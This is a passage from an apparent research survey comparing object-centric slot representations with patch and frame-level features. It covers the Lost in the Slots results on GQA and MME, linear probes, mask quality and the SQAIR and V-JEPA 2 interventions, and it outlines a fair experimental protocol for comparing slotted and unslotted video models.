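Newer slot models start from features of a pretrained image network, so we can ask what the slots add to those features and what they lose. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) studied this with still images. Like Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, they connected either the slots or the original patch features to a language model and asked it questions about new images.

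The patch features did better than the slots in almost every comparison. When the language model was Vicuna-7B and the image network was DINOv2, accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about objects and their relations, was 63.1% with patch features and 56.5% to 56.8% with three slot models. The gap was much larger when the language model had to locate an object from a description. On one such test, it scored 67.4 with patch features and at most 45.1 with slots.

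This is partly a comparison between hundreds of vectors and seven. For a closer match, Dey and colleagues averaged the DINOv2 features of the patches inside each slot's mask. This gives the same number of vectors for the same regions, without the slot model's own encoding. The table shows how well linear probes predicted an object's category and position from each version, and how the language model scored on MME, a broad test of image understanding. FT-DINOSAUR is the model they call FT-DINO.

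| Seven vectors per image | Category, % correct | Horizontal $R^2$ | Vertical $R^2$ | MME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAURv2, slots | 62.8 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1510 |
| DINOSAURv2, averaged patches | 62.8 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1537 |
| FT-DINOSAUR, slots | 49.1 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 1436 |
| FT-DINOSAUR, averaged patches | 61.2 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1614 |

FT-DINOSAUR's slots lose a lot of information about category and some about horizontal position. They still do worse than the averaged patches when the model uses 64 or 144 slots instead of seven. Dey and colleagues conclude that encoding a region as a slot discards information. But DINOSAURv2's slots match the averaged patches on every property in the table, so using slots does not necessarily cause this loss.

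Two differences between the models could explain this. FT-DINOSAUR adjusts its image network during training, while the averaged patches come from the original DINOv2, so its slots may score lower because the adjusted features contain less information about category, not because of the slots themselves. FT-DINOSAUR's slots also have 256 numbers each, compared with 768 for DINOSAURv2.

Using averaged patches also isolates the effect of mask quality, because the features stay the same while the masks change. The MME score was 1614 with FT-DINOSAUR's more accurate masks and 1537 with DINOSAURv2's. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth had found only a weak link between mask quality and correct answers across slot models, but better masks may well have helped those models too, with differences in the features hiding the effect.

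Dey and colleagues also argue that the patch features already separate objects better than slots do. They used a probe that takes the features of two patches, $x_i$ and $x_j$, and estimates the probability that both belong to the same object:

$$s=\sigma\left(x_i^{\top}Wx_j+b\right).$$

For slot models, two patches counted as the same object if both were in the same slot. On small objects, the probe was right 79.2% of the time and the best slot model 74.7%. On large objects, FT-DINOSAUR did better than the probe, 75.4% to 71.1%.

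However, the matrix $W$ comes from training on ADE20K, a dataset in which people have outlined the objects, while the slot models found their groups without any outlines. The comparison therefore shows that DINOv2's features contain enough information to group patches fairly well and that training with labels can extract it, but not that the features are already divided into objects that a person could look up.

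Labels help the patch features in the property tests too. Dey and colleagues compared slots with individual patches, using the true object outlines to choose patches from the six largest objects. The probe had to predict each patch's position rather than the whole object's. The averaged patches are a better comparison because they use the slot model's own masks.

One experiment in the same paper supports the idea of separating objects, though not the current slots. The researchers used an object detector to black out everything in an image that a question did not mention. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on questions about whether an object was present rose from 78.7% to 81.9%. In a further test, the model did better when blacking out affected only the background's patch features than when it affected the object's. So the features of other objects can lower a language model's accuracy even when the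 features are detailed.

### Looking up a value or training a readout

A person can read a ball's position and presence from SQAIR without labels, but still needs labels to check that these values are right. Reading the same properties from a frame-level code takes labels both to train a probe and to test it. Each property needs its own probe, and retraining the model means training new probes.

Training a probe also requires defining the object it should follow. "The blue ball" is enough when only one ball is blue. With two identical balls, the labels must refer to the balls' history, such as "the ball that started on the left", and the probe can work only if the code has preserved that history. Most of the strong results for frame-level models come from videos with a single ball or a fixed set of distinguishable objects, where this problem does not arise.

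Explicit variables also make it clear where to intervene. To move the blue ball in SQAIR, we change its position variable, and we can predict how far the ball should move. In V-JEPA 2, Joseph and colleagues needed dozens of probe axes, which they had to find with labelled videos, to change even the decoded direction of one ball.

An explicit variable can hold only what its designers thought to include. SQAIR has no variable for a ball's speed or material, or for whether two balls are about to collide. A frame-level code may contain all of these, and a researcher can look for them years after training with a probe trained on labelled examples. This may be the only option for questions that nobody anticipated.

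The contrast is also one of degree, because reading an object's colour or category requires a probe in SAVi and SQAIR too. A slot gives the probe fewer numbers to search. If a slot has stayed with the blue ball, a probe for the ball's colour can work from 64 or 128 numbers that mostly concern one region.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

No study here compares how easily a person can recover each object's position from slotted and unslotted video models under the same conditions. Saanum and colleagues come closest. They trained both kinds of model on the same videos with the same loss, but compared how well the models could predict.

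A fair test would train both models on the same videos, starting from the same image features, and give them states of the same size. If one model has seven slots of 64 numbers, the other should have a state of 448 numbers. The probes should have access to everything each model passes to its decoder or its next step.

Both models should get the same kind of probe, the same labelled examples and the same target, such as the position of the ball that started on the left. For the slotted model, the researcher should choose the slot in the first frame and keep it, because using the true positions to choose the best slot in every frame would hide identity switches. The test videos should include long occlusions and crossings of identical balls, and each probe should have access to frames from before an occlusion only through the model's stored state.

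The number of labelled videos should also vary. If the slotted model reaches a given accuracy with 10 labelled videos and the frame-level model needs 1,000, slots make the information easier to extract. If the frame-level model is still worse with 1,000, it may have lost the information or stored it in a form that this probe cannot use. A model with explicit position variables can also be scored with no labels.

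In the last part of the test, the researcher intervenes on each model's state to move one ball by 0.2, lets the model predict and draw the next frames, and uses a separate object detector to measure how far both balls have moved. The detector must not share any weights with the probe that supplied the change. The frame-level model may need hundreds of numbers changed at once, which is acceptable as long as the intended ball moves by 0.2 and the other continues as before.
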